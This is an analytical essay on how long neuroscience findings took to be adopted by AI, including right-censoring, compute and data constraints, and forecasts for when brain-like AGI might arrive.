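In 2026, the longest lag that can be observed for a finding from 2005 is 21 years, because any longer wait has not ended yet. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Suppose that every finding took exactly 25 years to be adopted and that neuroscientists published one a year. The finding from 2006 would not be adopted until 2031, so an observer in 2026 would have no completed lags to average for findings made after 2005. If the observer averaged the waits so far instead, from 20 years for the 2006 finding down to 1 year for the 2025 finding,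 the result would be 10.5 years. Compared with the 25 years for older findings, the lag would seem to have more than halved, although it had not changed.

Real lags vary, which makes the illusion more convincing, because some recent findings do have completed lags. Suppose that a third of findings take 5 years, a third take 25 and a third take 45, in every period. The true average is always 25, but this is what the observer sees:

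| Findings published | Lags completed by 2026 | Average of completed lags |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–1981 | 5, 25 and 45 years | 25 years |
| 1982–2001 | 5 and 25 years | 15 years |
| 2002–2021 | 5 years | 5 years |

The completed lags in the last row are real, as is the four-year lag between the findings on the fly's wiring and the hashing algorithm. But it is a mistake to compare the fastest recent transfers with a set of older ones that includes more of the slow transfers.

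### What a fair test needs

One remedy is to track every finding for the same length of time. A researcher could take the main findings from a neuroscience textbook of 1985 and from one of 2005, and ask what share of each list had reached a given stage of adoption within 20 years. Findings that nobody used would stay in the count. The lists would come from old textbooks because anyone choosing today will remember the findings that machine learning later used.

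The lags must also be measured to the same kind of end point. LeCun's 1989 network read digits from real mail, while the models in the recent cases were tested on benchmarks or in simulated mazes. Fukushima's 1969 network would meet that looser standard. The recent lags of 4 to 13 years are therefore better compared with the older lags to a first model, the shortest of which was 7 or 10 years and the longest 29.

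Failed attempts are harder to find. *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026) points out that people hear only about the brain-inspired designs that worked, because the others rarely lead to papers or products. It also argues that even when a design succeeds, it is very hard to tell whether the biological idea or an implementation detail was responsible. A claimed transfer should therefore count only after someone has replaced the brain-inspired part with an ordinary one of equal size and computation, as ARC Prize nearly did.

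Nobody seems to have run such a test. In the table of cases, no finding from any period reached wide adoption within 20 years, so comparing periods on that measure would show no change. With so few cases, chosen because people already discuss them, the comparison could hardly reveal a change even if one had occurred.

### Citations between the two fields

Citation studies avoid hand-picked cases by counting references across thousands of papers. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used Microsoft's database of academic papers to follow AI research from 1950 onwards. It found that modern AI papers refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science, and it describes AI's reliance on psychology and cognitive science as diminishing. Those two fields are not the same as neuroscience, so the result is only indirect evidence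 about the lag.

In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, found that the link between the fields is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. AI mostly supplies neuroscience with tools, and many of the ideas it takes in return are classical ones. A growing exchange therefore doesn't imply shorter lags. A 2026 paper that draws on complex cells, for example, is part of that exchange but uses a finding that is 64 years old.

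Fontaine (2025) studied the spread of AI into neuroscience in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, and found that about 3 per cent of neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020 (26,374 of 855,691) had AI-related keywords. AI methods developed in one part of neuroscience tended to stay there.

One of The Transmitter's two commentaries on Duarte's analysis objects that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. The objection is fair, since a citation count would miss that McClelland's training in sensory physiology helped lead him to neural networks. But citations can also exaggerate influence, as the references to the hippocampus in the 2015 deep Q-network paper probably do.

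The other commentary argues that the rising number of brain-inspired AI papers amounts to a substantial presence. That number can rise even as the share of such papers falls. If 100 of 1,000 AI papers drew on neuroscience in one year and 500 of 10,000 did later, the number would have grown fivefold while the share halved. The chance that somebody tries out a new finding probably depends more on the number of interested researchers than on their share of the field. The commentary also notes that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain, though that alone doesn't establish influence.

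### First use and wide adoption

The time from a finding to the first program that uses it has probably shortened somewhat. At least three findings published since 2005 led to working programs within 13 years, with documented links to the brain research. But Fukushima's early network shows that such speed was already possible in the 1960s. Both fields also now have far more researchers, so a few quick transfers would occur even if the typical lag had stayed the same.

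There is no evidence that the lag before wide adoption has shortened. Every finding in the table that reached lasting wide adoption through a well-documented path dates from 1962 or earlier. This is not evidence that the lag has grown either, because findings made since 2005 would not yet be widely adopted even if their lag were only 25 years, half that of the visual hierarchy. If protected synapses became standard in leading systems by 2034, they would be the first documented case of a lag of 25 years or less.

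## Whether missing compute and data or missing ideas caused the delays

Wide adoption came 50 years after Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper on the visual hierarchy and 98 years after Adrian's 1914 paper on the all-or-none impulse. Engineers could have read both papers all that time, so something else was missing. A binding constraint is the missing element that would have ended the wait, whether an idea, computing power, data or suitable tools.

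### The readiness argument and its rival

McClelland's account in the Stanford HAI interview is a short version of the most common explanation. Spelled out, this readiness argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The idea was already in print. LeCun's team had trained a convolutional network with backpropagation by 1989.
2. The idea worked very well once fast hardware and large labelled datasets existed, as AlexNet showed in 2012.
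3. Nobody added anything else essential in between.
4. So the wait was for hardware and data.

The first two premises are documented. The third is doubtful, because AlexNet also had rectified units and dropout, which the 1989 network lacked. The argument therefore depends on whether such additions were essential or just helpful.

The rival argument is that small technical fixes were essential. A deep network can fail because its starting weights are too small, its S-shaped units lose the error signal, or it memorises its training examples. Each remedy takes a few lines of code, but a network that lacks one of them may learn almost nothing, even on a faster computer. In *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton blamed the decline of deep networks on a shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of optimizing the weights. He proposed pre-training on unlabelled data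 as a remedy for both. Glorot and colleagues found that networks of rectified units hardly needed pre-training when labelled data was plentiful.

Researchers can test these arguments by combining old and new methods, hardware and data. If only hardware and data were missing, old methods should do well with new hardware and data. If ideas were missing, new methods should greatly improve an old network even on its original data.

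### Old methods on a new chip

By 2010 the best systems for reading handwritten digits used convolution, pre-training or combinations of several kinds of classifier. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked whether plain deep networks couldn't learn or only needed more training time. They trained five fully connected networks, with two to nine hidden layers, on a graphics card. They used ordinary backpropagation, S-shaped units and small random starting weights, without convolution, pre-training or dropout.

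The best network had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights. It misclassified 35 of 10,000 test digits, while the best earlier systems had misclassified 39 and 40. Plain networks were clearly no worse, though the margin is too small to prove that they were better. The network with nine hidden layers made 44 errors, so vanishing gradients had not stopped it from learning.

The best network took 114.5 hours to train on a graphics card. An ordinary processor of the time was about 40 times slower, so it would have needed about six months. Processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so they would have needed at least ten years.

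One part of the recipe was new, however. Before each pass through the data, the program rotated, stretched and warped every digit, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Patrice Simard and colleagues had published the warping method in 2003. Using it, their plain network with a single hidden layer of 800 units made 70 errors. The best plain network trained without altered images had made 160, which Hinton and colleagues later reduced with dropout. These networks differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that warping removed more errors than the extra size and training time.

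The experiment supports the readiness argument on digits, except for that one idea. In a follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reduced the errors to 31 by combining several such networks. But digits are small, centred and fairly uniform, so neither result is good evidence that plain networks could have handled photographs.

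### New methods on old data

Karpathy ran the opposite experiment in 2022. He rebuilt the 1989 digit network, which had 9,760 adjustable weights, and trained it on his laptop in 90 seconds instead of three days. The original images seem to be lost, so he used digits from a later collection and shrank them to the old size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then added modern techniques one at a time and separately tried a training set about seven times larger.

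| Techniques, each added to those above | Errors with 7,291 training images | Errors with 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 | 54 |
| A loss function designed for choosing among categories | 87 | – |
| A newer optimizer | 72 | – |
| Shifting the images by up to one pixel | 43 | – |
| Dropout and rectified units | 32 | 24 |

The new techniques removed 61 per cent of the errors without more data, while more data with the old techniques removed only 34 per cent. The new techniques would have lengthened the original training from 3 days to about 12, so LeCun's team could have used them in 1989 if anyone had known of them.

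That is good evidence for the rival argument, but the largest single gain came from shifting the images, which imitates having more data. Training on the larger set also took more computation than its size suggests. Karpathy ran 100 passes over 50,000 images, about 30 times as many presentations as in the original training. This would have taken the 1989 workstation three months.

Karpathy also knew from 33 years of other people's work which techniques to try. He cut the error rate from about 4 per cent to 1.6, a small improvement compared with the advance from reading digits in 1989 to recognizing photographs in 2012. He concluded that he would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

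### The gap in computing power

Training a network takes about six operations per connection for each example. The forward pass takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. The last row of the table uses Llama 3.1, a language model for which Meta published the figures needed for this rough estimate.

| System | Connections used per example | Examples processed | Training operations |
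|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, 1989 | 64,000 | 168,000 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 0.7 billion | 108 million (90 passes) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion tokens | 4 × 10²⁵ |

The largest training runs of 2026 have probably used at least ten times as much as Llama 3.1, but developers rarely publish the numbers.

Training AlexNet took about 7 million times as much computation as training the digit network. The 1989 workstation would have needed nearly 60,000 years to do it. Better ideas would have shortened that, but not by enough. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Even with those improvements, the workstation would have needed about 1,300 years.

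The 44-fold saving equals five to eight years of hardware progress if computing power per euro grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, the rate given by Cireşan and his co-authors. Someone with the knowledge of 2019 might therefore have matched AlexNet between 2004 and 2007. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of about a hundred vision models, gives a faster pace of algorithmic improvement, equivalent to doubling computing power every nine months. Seven years at that pace would equal 9 to 14 years of hardware progress.

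On these estimates, missing ideas could explain between 5 and 14 of the 23 years from 1989 to 2012. The calculation assumes that somebody would have collected a million labelled photographs sooner.

### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) extended a version of the readiness argument to all of AI. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision first tried to build in human knowledge of the subject. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton attributed this pattern to researchers planning as if computing power will stay constant, although far more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical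 project takes.

Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" don't show that computation is enough. The general methods he praises, search and learning, are ideas too, and he says that in speech recognition someone had to find a way to use the computation. He also picked four successes, and a fair count would include general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. He grants that modern vision networks kept convolution. He argues against building in knowledge of objects, space or phonemes by hand, and his advice to build in only methods of discovery leaves room for principles of learning taken from the brain.

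The neuroscientist Ankit Patel was harsher, telling his colleagues in *Neuroscience → AI* (2023) that engineering intelligence "mostly just needs more Data and more Compute" and that funders should be far more sceptical of expensive experiments meant to advance AI. He made an exception for ideas from neuroscience, because they cost little to test in software. His own list of an AI engineer's worries includes architecture, learning algorithms and regularizers, all areas where a new idea can help.

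For deep learning, the kind of hardware may have mattered as much as the amount. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, whatever its other merits. An ordinary processor does mostly one thing at a time and exchanges data with memory through a narrow channel. Training a network consists largely of matrix multiplications, which a graphics chip can split into many small calculations and do at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

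As early as the start of the 1980s, essays collected in *Parallel Models of Associative Memory* argued from biological evidence that neural networks would require massively parallel machines. But the parallel computers of that decade mostly suited logic programming, and custom chips for neural networks were too expensive to revise without a consumer market. Software was another obstacle. AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which were awkward for neural networks, and until 2007 training a network on a graphics card meant rewriting the algorithm as a series of graphics operations.

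LeCun's team trained a network with several layers on ordinary processors in 1989, so Hooker goes too far in claiming that this was impossible, though she is right that researchers couldn't train large networks that way. She also concedes that nobody can rerun history with different chips to see which ideas would have succeeded.

Her argument implies that poor performance on present chips is weak evidence against ideas that have not yet been adopted, including spiking networks. Capsule networks, a 2017 computer vision design, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialized chips that researchers use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that chips tuned to transformers might hold back alternatives such as generating text by diffusion.

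### Breakthroughs and datasets

Another version of the readiness argument emphasizes data over hardware. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* compares the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six well-known successes.

| Success | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
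| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| Google's recognition of photographs, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than 3, which, according to the essay, suggests that datasets might have been the limiting factor.

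Six famous cases are too few to establish this, and the method of dating favours the conclusion. The essay dates each algorithm from a distant ancestor and each dataset from a recent release. For example, it counts the 2014 photograph system as a variant of the 1989 convolutional network, so the comparison leaves out everything people learned about training deep networks in between. The datasets would also be recent even if data had never been a constraint. If a field releases a new dataset every four years and everyone switches to it, the dataset behind a breakthrough will be about two years old on average, whatever was holding the field back.

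It is also debatable which ingredient was key. Edge credits Deep Blue's victory to a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, whereas Sutton credits it to search on special hardware. A better test would start from datasets, including those that nobody used for anything notable, and count how many led to a breakthrough within a few years.

LeCun gives more direct testimony that data mattered. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, he recalls that interest in neural networks faded after the 1980s because they needed a lot of training data, which was expensive to collect, so they suited few applications. He stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002.

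### Gains that depend on scale

All of these arguments assume that an idea has a fixed value, but recent studies of language models suggest that some ideas become more valuable as the training run grows.

Gundlach and colleagues measured each improvement by how many times more computation a model needs to reach the same accuracy without it. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms improved by a total factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In small transformers, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the changes they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two each. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM (a recurrent network with a built-in memory) to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate effects would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

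They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers improved computing efficiency by a factor of 352, and dividing the budget better between model size and amount of text improved it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, these changes made up 88 per cent of the total gain they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale.

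The figure of 352 is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³. Gundlach et al. also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs. The measured part of the trend, from 7.9 to 29, doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly distinguishes innovations that need a lot of computation, such as the transformer, from those that help even when computation is scarce, such as layer normalization. It attributes more of the overall progress to the second group than Gundlach and colleagues do.

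*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) measured the effects of models and data separately by training combinations of model recipes from 2019 to 2025 and public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0 and six years of better models a factor of 3.7. The comparison begins after the transformer's arrival, so it leaves out the largest gain in the other study. The factor of 3.7 also leaves out what may be the main benefit of the model improvements, which was to keep very large training runs from breaking down. Much of the better data also came from better ideas, such as training one program to select the text that would most improve another.

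If an idea's value grows with scale, its inventor can test it fairly, see little benefit and give it up. The Vision Transformer, for example, caught up with convolutional networks only when it was trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, so a researcher who had only ImageNet would have had good reason to drop it.

### How cheap computation speeds up the search for ideas

Trying 20 variants of the 1989 digit network would have taken two months on LeCun's workstation but takes half an hour on Karpathy's laptop. Some ideas may have been missing in 1989 because each attempt to find them took so long. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the AlexNet paper, makes a similar point about the faster training of rectified linear units.

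The same thing happens at the scale of current models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer can find out which ones fail only by paying for the large run. Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. For about two years, developers trained models that were too large for the amount of text they used. Correcting the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and finding it required many expensive runs.

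Some ideas take less computation to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computation went into developing 36 innovations used in two recent language models. A team limited to the computation that trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could have developed half of them. This is weak evidence that ideas don't depend much on hardware, because a limit that is tight today would have been far beyond what researchers had in the 1990s. GPT-2's training took thousands of times as much computation as even AlexNet's.

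Byrnes uses the history of language models to compare two views of research. In the first view, people quickly get close to the best that the available data and hardware allow. In the second, discovering the many possible improvements takes thousands of person-years. He leans towards the first because he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer add up to only about a factor of ten. He calls this weak evidence and says he has never trained a language model himself.

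Ideas also affect how useful hardware is. Warping the digits, for example, turned spare computing power into training data. Compute, data and ideas were each of little use without the others, so assigning them fixed shares of the credit is misleading. Whichever was missing at the time held back progress, and that could change. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, one of AlexNet's makers, describes such shifts in the recent past, with an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and then another age of research.

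### Multilayer learning, convolution and replay

Before 1986, multilayer learning was held back by a missing idea. Rosenblatt wanted to train hidden layers but did not know how. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of 1964, could perform up to about 3 million operations a second, so in principle it could have trained the 1989 digit network in less than a day. After 1986, the limits were mainly computing power and data, as the plain networks of 2010 showed. Much deeper networks again required new ideas. The first feedforward networks with hundreds of layers appeared in 2015, after researchers added connections that let signals bypass layers.

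The main obstacle to adopting convolution also changed at the end of the 1980s. From 1962 to 1989, engineers mostly lacked ideas. They needed a way to turn Hubel and Wiesel's scheme into a working network, and then a good way to train it. Hardware also contributed to this delay, since Fukushima's computer didn't have enough memory for a larger neocognitron. From 1989 to 2012, engineers mostly lacked computing power and labelled photographs. Better techniques could have shortened this second delay by several years, but removing most of it would also have required getting the photographs sooner.

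The cause of the delay is less certain for experience replay, because nobody seems to have rerun Lin's agent on modern hardware. Lin's algorithm needed little change, and convolutional networks already existed when he published it. Data was probably not the constraint, despite the Atari entry in the table of datasets, because the games dated from the 1970s and 1980s and an agent produces its own training data by playing. Computing power clearly held the work back, since learning a single game took the deep Q-network very roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, which would have taken the 1989 workstation several centuries. Discouragement probably added to the delay. Theorists had shown that estimates like Lin's could diverge, and for years nobody had the computing power to test how well they worked in practice.

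## What past lags imply for when brain-like AGI could arrive

In all of these cases, the date of a working system depended largely on whichever ingredient came last. A simple model applies the same idea to brain-like AGI. Let $I$ be the year in which someone first has all the necessary ideas, $C$ the year in which enough computing power becomes affordable, and $E$ the years of engineering that follow:

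$$\text{arrival} = \max(I, C) + E$$

For convolutional networks, $I$ was 1989, when LeCun's team had the main ideas. Enough hardware and labelled photographs existed by about 2010, and adding two years of engineering gives 2012. The model is crude, because better techniques would have reduced the computing power needed. But a single lag combines three inputs that can change independently.

### Dates under three assumptions

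The necessary ideas include any missing finding about the brain and a theory that turns it into an algorithm. The table starts from possible dates for that finding. A long lag is 25 to 50 years from the finding to a working system, and a short lag is 2 to 10 years. The short lag assumes that computers are already fast enough and that engineers see at once how to use the finding.

| Assumption | Year of the crucial finding | Years to a working system | Arrival |
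|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, finding already old | 2003 | 25 to 50 | 2028 to 2053 |
| Long lag, finding new | 2026 | 25 to 50 | 2051 to 2076 |
| Short lag, computing power ready | 2026 | 2 to 10 | 2028 to 2036 |
| Finding still to come, then a short lag | 2035 to 2075 | 2 to 10 | 2037 to 2085 |
| Finding still to come, then a long lag | 2035 to 2075 | 25 to 50 | 2060 to 2125 |

The dates cover almost a century. Even a long lag could mean an early arrival. If the crucial finding were the 2003 result on dendrites, a 25-year lag would end in 2028, as early as the most optimistic date for a short lag.

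In the model, the arrival date depends most on when the ideas come together. If that happens in 2040, computing power is already sufficient, and engineering takes five years, the arrival date is 2045. Varying the engineering time from 2 to 10 years moves that date by 8 years. Delaying sufficient computing power until 2035 changes nothing, because the ideas would still come later. Moving the ideas from 2030 to 2070 moves the arrival by 40 years. These ranges are guesses, but the one for ideas has to be wide, since nobody knows exactly what is missing.

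### Copying the principles without understanding the whole brain

Byrnes expects the ideas to arrive fairly soon, although many neuroscientists think understanding the brain will take centuries. He thinks they mean a different task, explaining what every circuit does and how. This is hard even for the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have studied it for decades without fully explaining how its cells produce their rhythms. But a programmer who needs a rhythm can write a sine function in one line. Similarly, cochlear implants have given useful hearing to more than 200,000 people without reproducing the cells of the inner ear.

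Byrnes therefore reaches the odd conclusion that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to work out than the complete nervous system of a microscopic worm. Researchers know which human abilities they have to explain, such as using language and inventing technology. Any detail of the worm's neurons might help it survive in some rare situation or might be a useless side effect, and finding out which is very hard.

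Byrnes also thinks that an AGI needs only part of what the brain contains. More than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, belongs to what he calls the learning subsystem, which starts with almost no knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds inborn reactions and supplies the reward signals. He expects an AGI to need the learning algorithms plus a few drives, such as curiosity and perhaps a tendency to attend to human speech. He thinks it could do without social instincts, because some sociopaths understand the world well and carry out elaborate plans. He considers such an AGI very dangerous, which is why he works on the problem. A competent researcher might find a sufficient set of drives after a couple of tries, or it might be very hard.

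Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* builds on this division and argues that neuroscience will still produce surprises. Its author proposed in 2016 that evolution built many highly specific cost functions (measures of error or success) to train different parts of the cortex. If general intelligence depends on many such functions, a few simple drives won't be enough and $I$ moves later.

The example of the crab's stomach also makes the job look easier than it is, because everyone knows what that circuit is for. A programmer can replace a mechanism with a line of code only after someone has identified its function, and there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Gershman's argument that data make sense only in the light of a theory applies here too. Dasgupta and his co-authors could recognise the algorithm in the fly's sense of smell within four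 years because computer scientists had already invented hashing. Nobody knows whether the theory needed to explain the cortex already exists.

### The lifetime anchor

Estimates of $C$ often start from the brain's computation. In a 2020 draft report, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra included a "lifetime anchor", the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood. Joe Carlsmith had estimated that matching the brain would take roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so the total is about $10^{24}$ operations. Training Llama 3.1 took about 40 times as many operations.

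Cotra doubted that so little computation would be enough to train AGI. She multiplied the figure by a factor centred on 1,000, to allow for computers being less efficient than brains, and still gave the anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast. Current networks need far more data than people do, and human inventions tend to use more energy than their biological counterparts. She added that if so little computation were enough, developers could have trained such a system years earlier.

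Byrnes replied in 2021 that a different learning algorithm might need much less data, so the amount current networks need is poor evidence. Carlsmith had already converted the activity of synapses into computer operations, so a further penalty for computers would count the same inefficiency twice. Developers also could not have run an algorithm that nobody knows. Byrnes thinks the penalty factor should be below 1, because a programmer can replace many neurons with a short calculation, such as the sine function. By 2025 he was guessing that brain-like AGI would need 1,000 times less training computation than language models used in 2022.

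The table applies the price from the previous estimate of a lifetime's computation, 200,000 dollars for about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 2025.

| Estimate | Operations | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | about 13,000 dollars |
| Lifetime anchor | $10^{24}$ | about 670,000 dollars |
| Lifetime anchor times 1,000 | $10^{27}$ | about 670 million dollars |

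The highest figure is 50,000 times the lowest, but this hardly affects the arrival date. The largest training runs of 2026 have probably used at least $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so the biggest companies should be able to perform even $10^{27}$ before 2030. The difference matters much more for who could build such a system. If Byrnes's guess is right, tens of thousands of people and groups could afford to.

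A more serious doubt is whether a lifetime is the right period to count. The anchor assumes that the cortex starts out untrained, but researchers disagree about this, as *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly thinks the cortex learns from scratch. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think evolution equipped it with specialised modules, and others compare evolution to the pre-training of a neural network. If either group is right, engineers would have to supply whatever evolution put there, either through more computation or by copying it, and the lifetime figure is too low by an unknown amount. Byrnes answers that humans have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. That limits how much knowledge evolution could have stored in the cortex, although it leaves room for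 useful starting points.

### From an algorithm to a working system

To estimate $E$, Byrnes looked at the history of deep learning. AlexNet appeared in 2012, and by 2019 developers had standard software, specialised chips and a language model with over a billion parameters. Much of that infrastructure would also work for a different learning algorithm, so in 2021 he guessed that the equivalent phase would take three to six years instead of seven. He now expects it to add only a couple of years.

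Training would take much longer if the system had to learn at the speed of a child. A 30-year training run would take longer than every other part of the engineering and push even the short-lag dates past 2055. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, used about $10^{23}$ operations in 14 days, so comparable hardware could perform $10^{24}$ in 140 days. Training this quickly works only if many copies of the system can learn at once and pool their experience. Some learning has to happen in order. For example, a student needs multiplication before advanced algebra. But as one commenter pointed out to Byrnes, animals have no means of copying and merging themselves, so the fact that they never pool experience this way is little evidence that their learning algorithms couldn't.

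Training with a physical robot would also be slow. Byrnes thinks books, videos and virtual environments could replace most physical practice. His revised series mentions Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who became an acclaimed author and poet despite lifelong quadriplegia.

His most disputed claim is that little work will remain once a brain-like system can do something impressive that language models can't. He expects it to far surpass people after 0 to 30 person-years of further research, done within about two calendar years at most. Such a system would not get a head start from imitating human text, so most of the work would come before it was useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player, but little more to surpass the best players.

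A commenter used the same family of programs to argue instead for slower progress, estimating that going from skilled to far superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much computation. Early versions of a brain-like algorithm might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, and closing that gap would take time. Developers could also combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text, which would make weak versions useful and progress more gradual.

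Another commenter added that evolution works by small steps that are each useful, so a partial copy of the brain's algorithm should be partly useful too. That doesn't quite follow, as a third commenter's example illustrates. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from simpler engines that worked, but someone who copies its parts one by one may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

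Byrnes forecasts superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or between 2031 and 2051 counting from the January 2026 revision of his series. He allows that it could come earlier or later. He does not base this estimate on the lags of past findings. He defends the early end by noting that only five years separated the first large language models from GPT-4, and the late end by noting that important problems can stay open for decades.

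### Why nobody has found it yet

If a much better kind of AI is possible, somebody should have found it by now, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that in very profitable technologies, people rarely make sudden breakthroughs that they could have made many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These examples are weak support for the idea that a better kind of AI has been overlooked, because anyone can collect a handful of overlooked inventions without knowing how many searches for others found nothing.

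His example of the nuclear chain reaction is more helpful. Engineers could not have built a reactor much earlier, even with more money, because physicists did not yet know enough about the nucleus. A similar gap in knowledge about learning could be holding back brain-like AGI.

He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) has since reported that Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's language model, Claude. The 167 years between conjecture and proof support Byrnes's point that a problem can stay open for a very long time even when many able people want the answer. But the proof counts against his prediction that language models would remain ordinary research aids, comparable to search engines and programming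 software.

His main answer to the objection is the cortex. People learn languages, found companies and invent new sciences, so some algorithm makes this possible, and if current AI can't do all of it, there is something left to discover. This argument shows that a solution exists, but not how long it will take to find. Birds showed throughout human history that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but people didn't fly a powered airplane until 1903.

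### An old field with fewer new insights

The reader who objected that neuroscience is a fairly old field and still has no core algorithm of intelligence has a point, though its weight depends on how we count. Suppose we know only that people have searched for $N$ years without success. A simple rule of thumb puts the chance of success in the next $t$ years at

$$\frac{t}{N+t}$$

Counting from McCulloch and Pitts's paper in 1943, $N$ is 83, and the chance for the next 25 years is 25/108, or 23 per cent. But neuroscience is much larger than it was in 1943, so it makes more sense to count effort than years. If effort doubles every ten years, the next decade will bring as much as all the previous ones combined. The same rule then gives 50 per cent for the next 10 years and 82 per cent for the next 25. The doubling time is only an illustration, and the rule applies only if there is an algorithm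 to find. Because the estimates differ so much, the age of the field is weak evidence about when brain-like AGI could arrive.

A trend in how useful neuroscience has been to AI would be better evidence. In a 2022 discussion of the article by Zador and colleagues, one critic argued that insights from neuroscience had steadily become less important to AI, while scaling up simple systems had worked better than almost all sceptics expected. The critic cited a survey of language-processing researchers in which about 17 per cent, probably a record share, thought scaling would solve practically any problem. In the same survey, 60 per cent expected a result from linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the field's top five results in 2030, which gives some support to the other side. David Sussillo, writing for The Transmitter, also describes neuroscience and AI as diverging, but looks for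 places where they might still meet.

The cases of lasting adoption fit the critic's account, since they all start from findings made by 1962. Newer findings have had less time to be adopted, so right-censoring explains part of the pattern. Byrnes could also accept the trend without giving up his forecast. He thinks developers of language models already know about the brain's smaller tricks, such as temporal-difference learning, and use them where they help, but lack the algorithm of the cortex. Once someone understands that algorithm in outline, he expects researchers to fill in the details quickly from some 100,000 existing papers on the brain.

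### If language models get there first

Language models may reach AGI before anyone finds a brain-like algorithm, although Byrnes does not believe they can. He argues that billions of people developed language, science and a world economy from nothing, and that billions of today's language models could not do the same in thousands of years. Nobody can test this by experiment. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a language model can help produce important knowledge that was not in its training text, but Byrnes's doubt is about whether such models can keep building on their own discoveries indefinitely.

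An AGI based on language models could delay brain-like AGI because developers would have less reason to look for another algorithm, just as backpropagation has left them with little need for predictive coding. It could also speed up the arrival of brain-like AGI by finding the brain-like algorithm itself.

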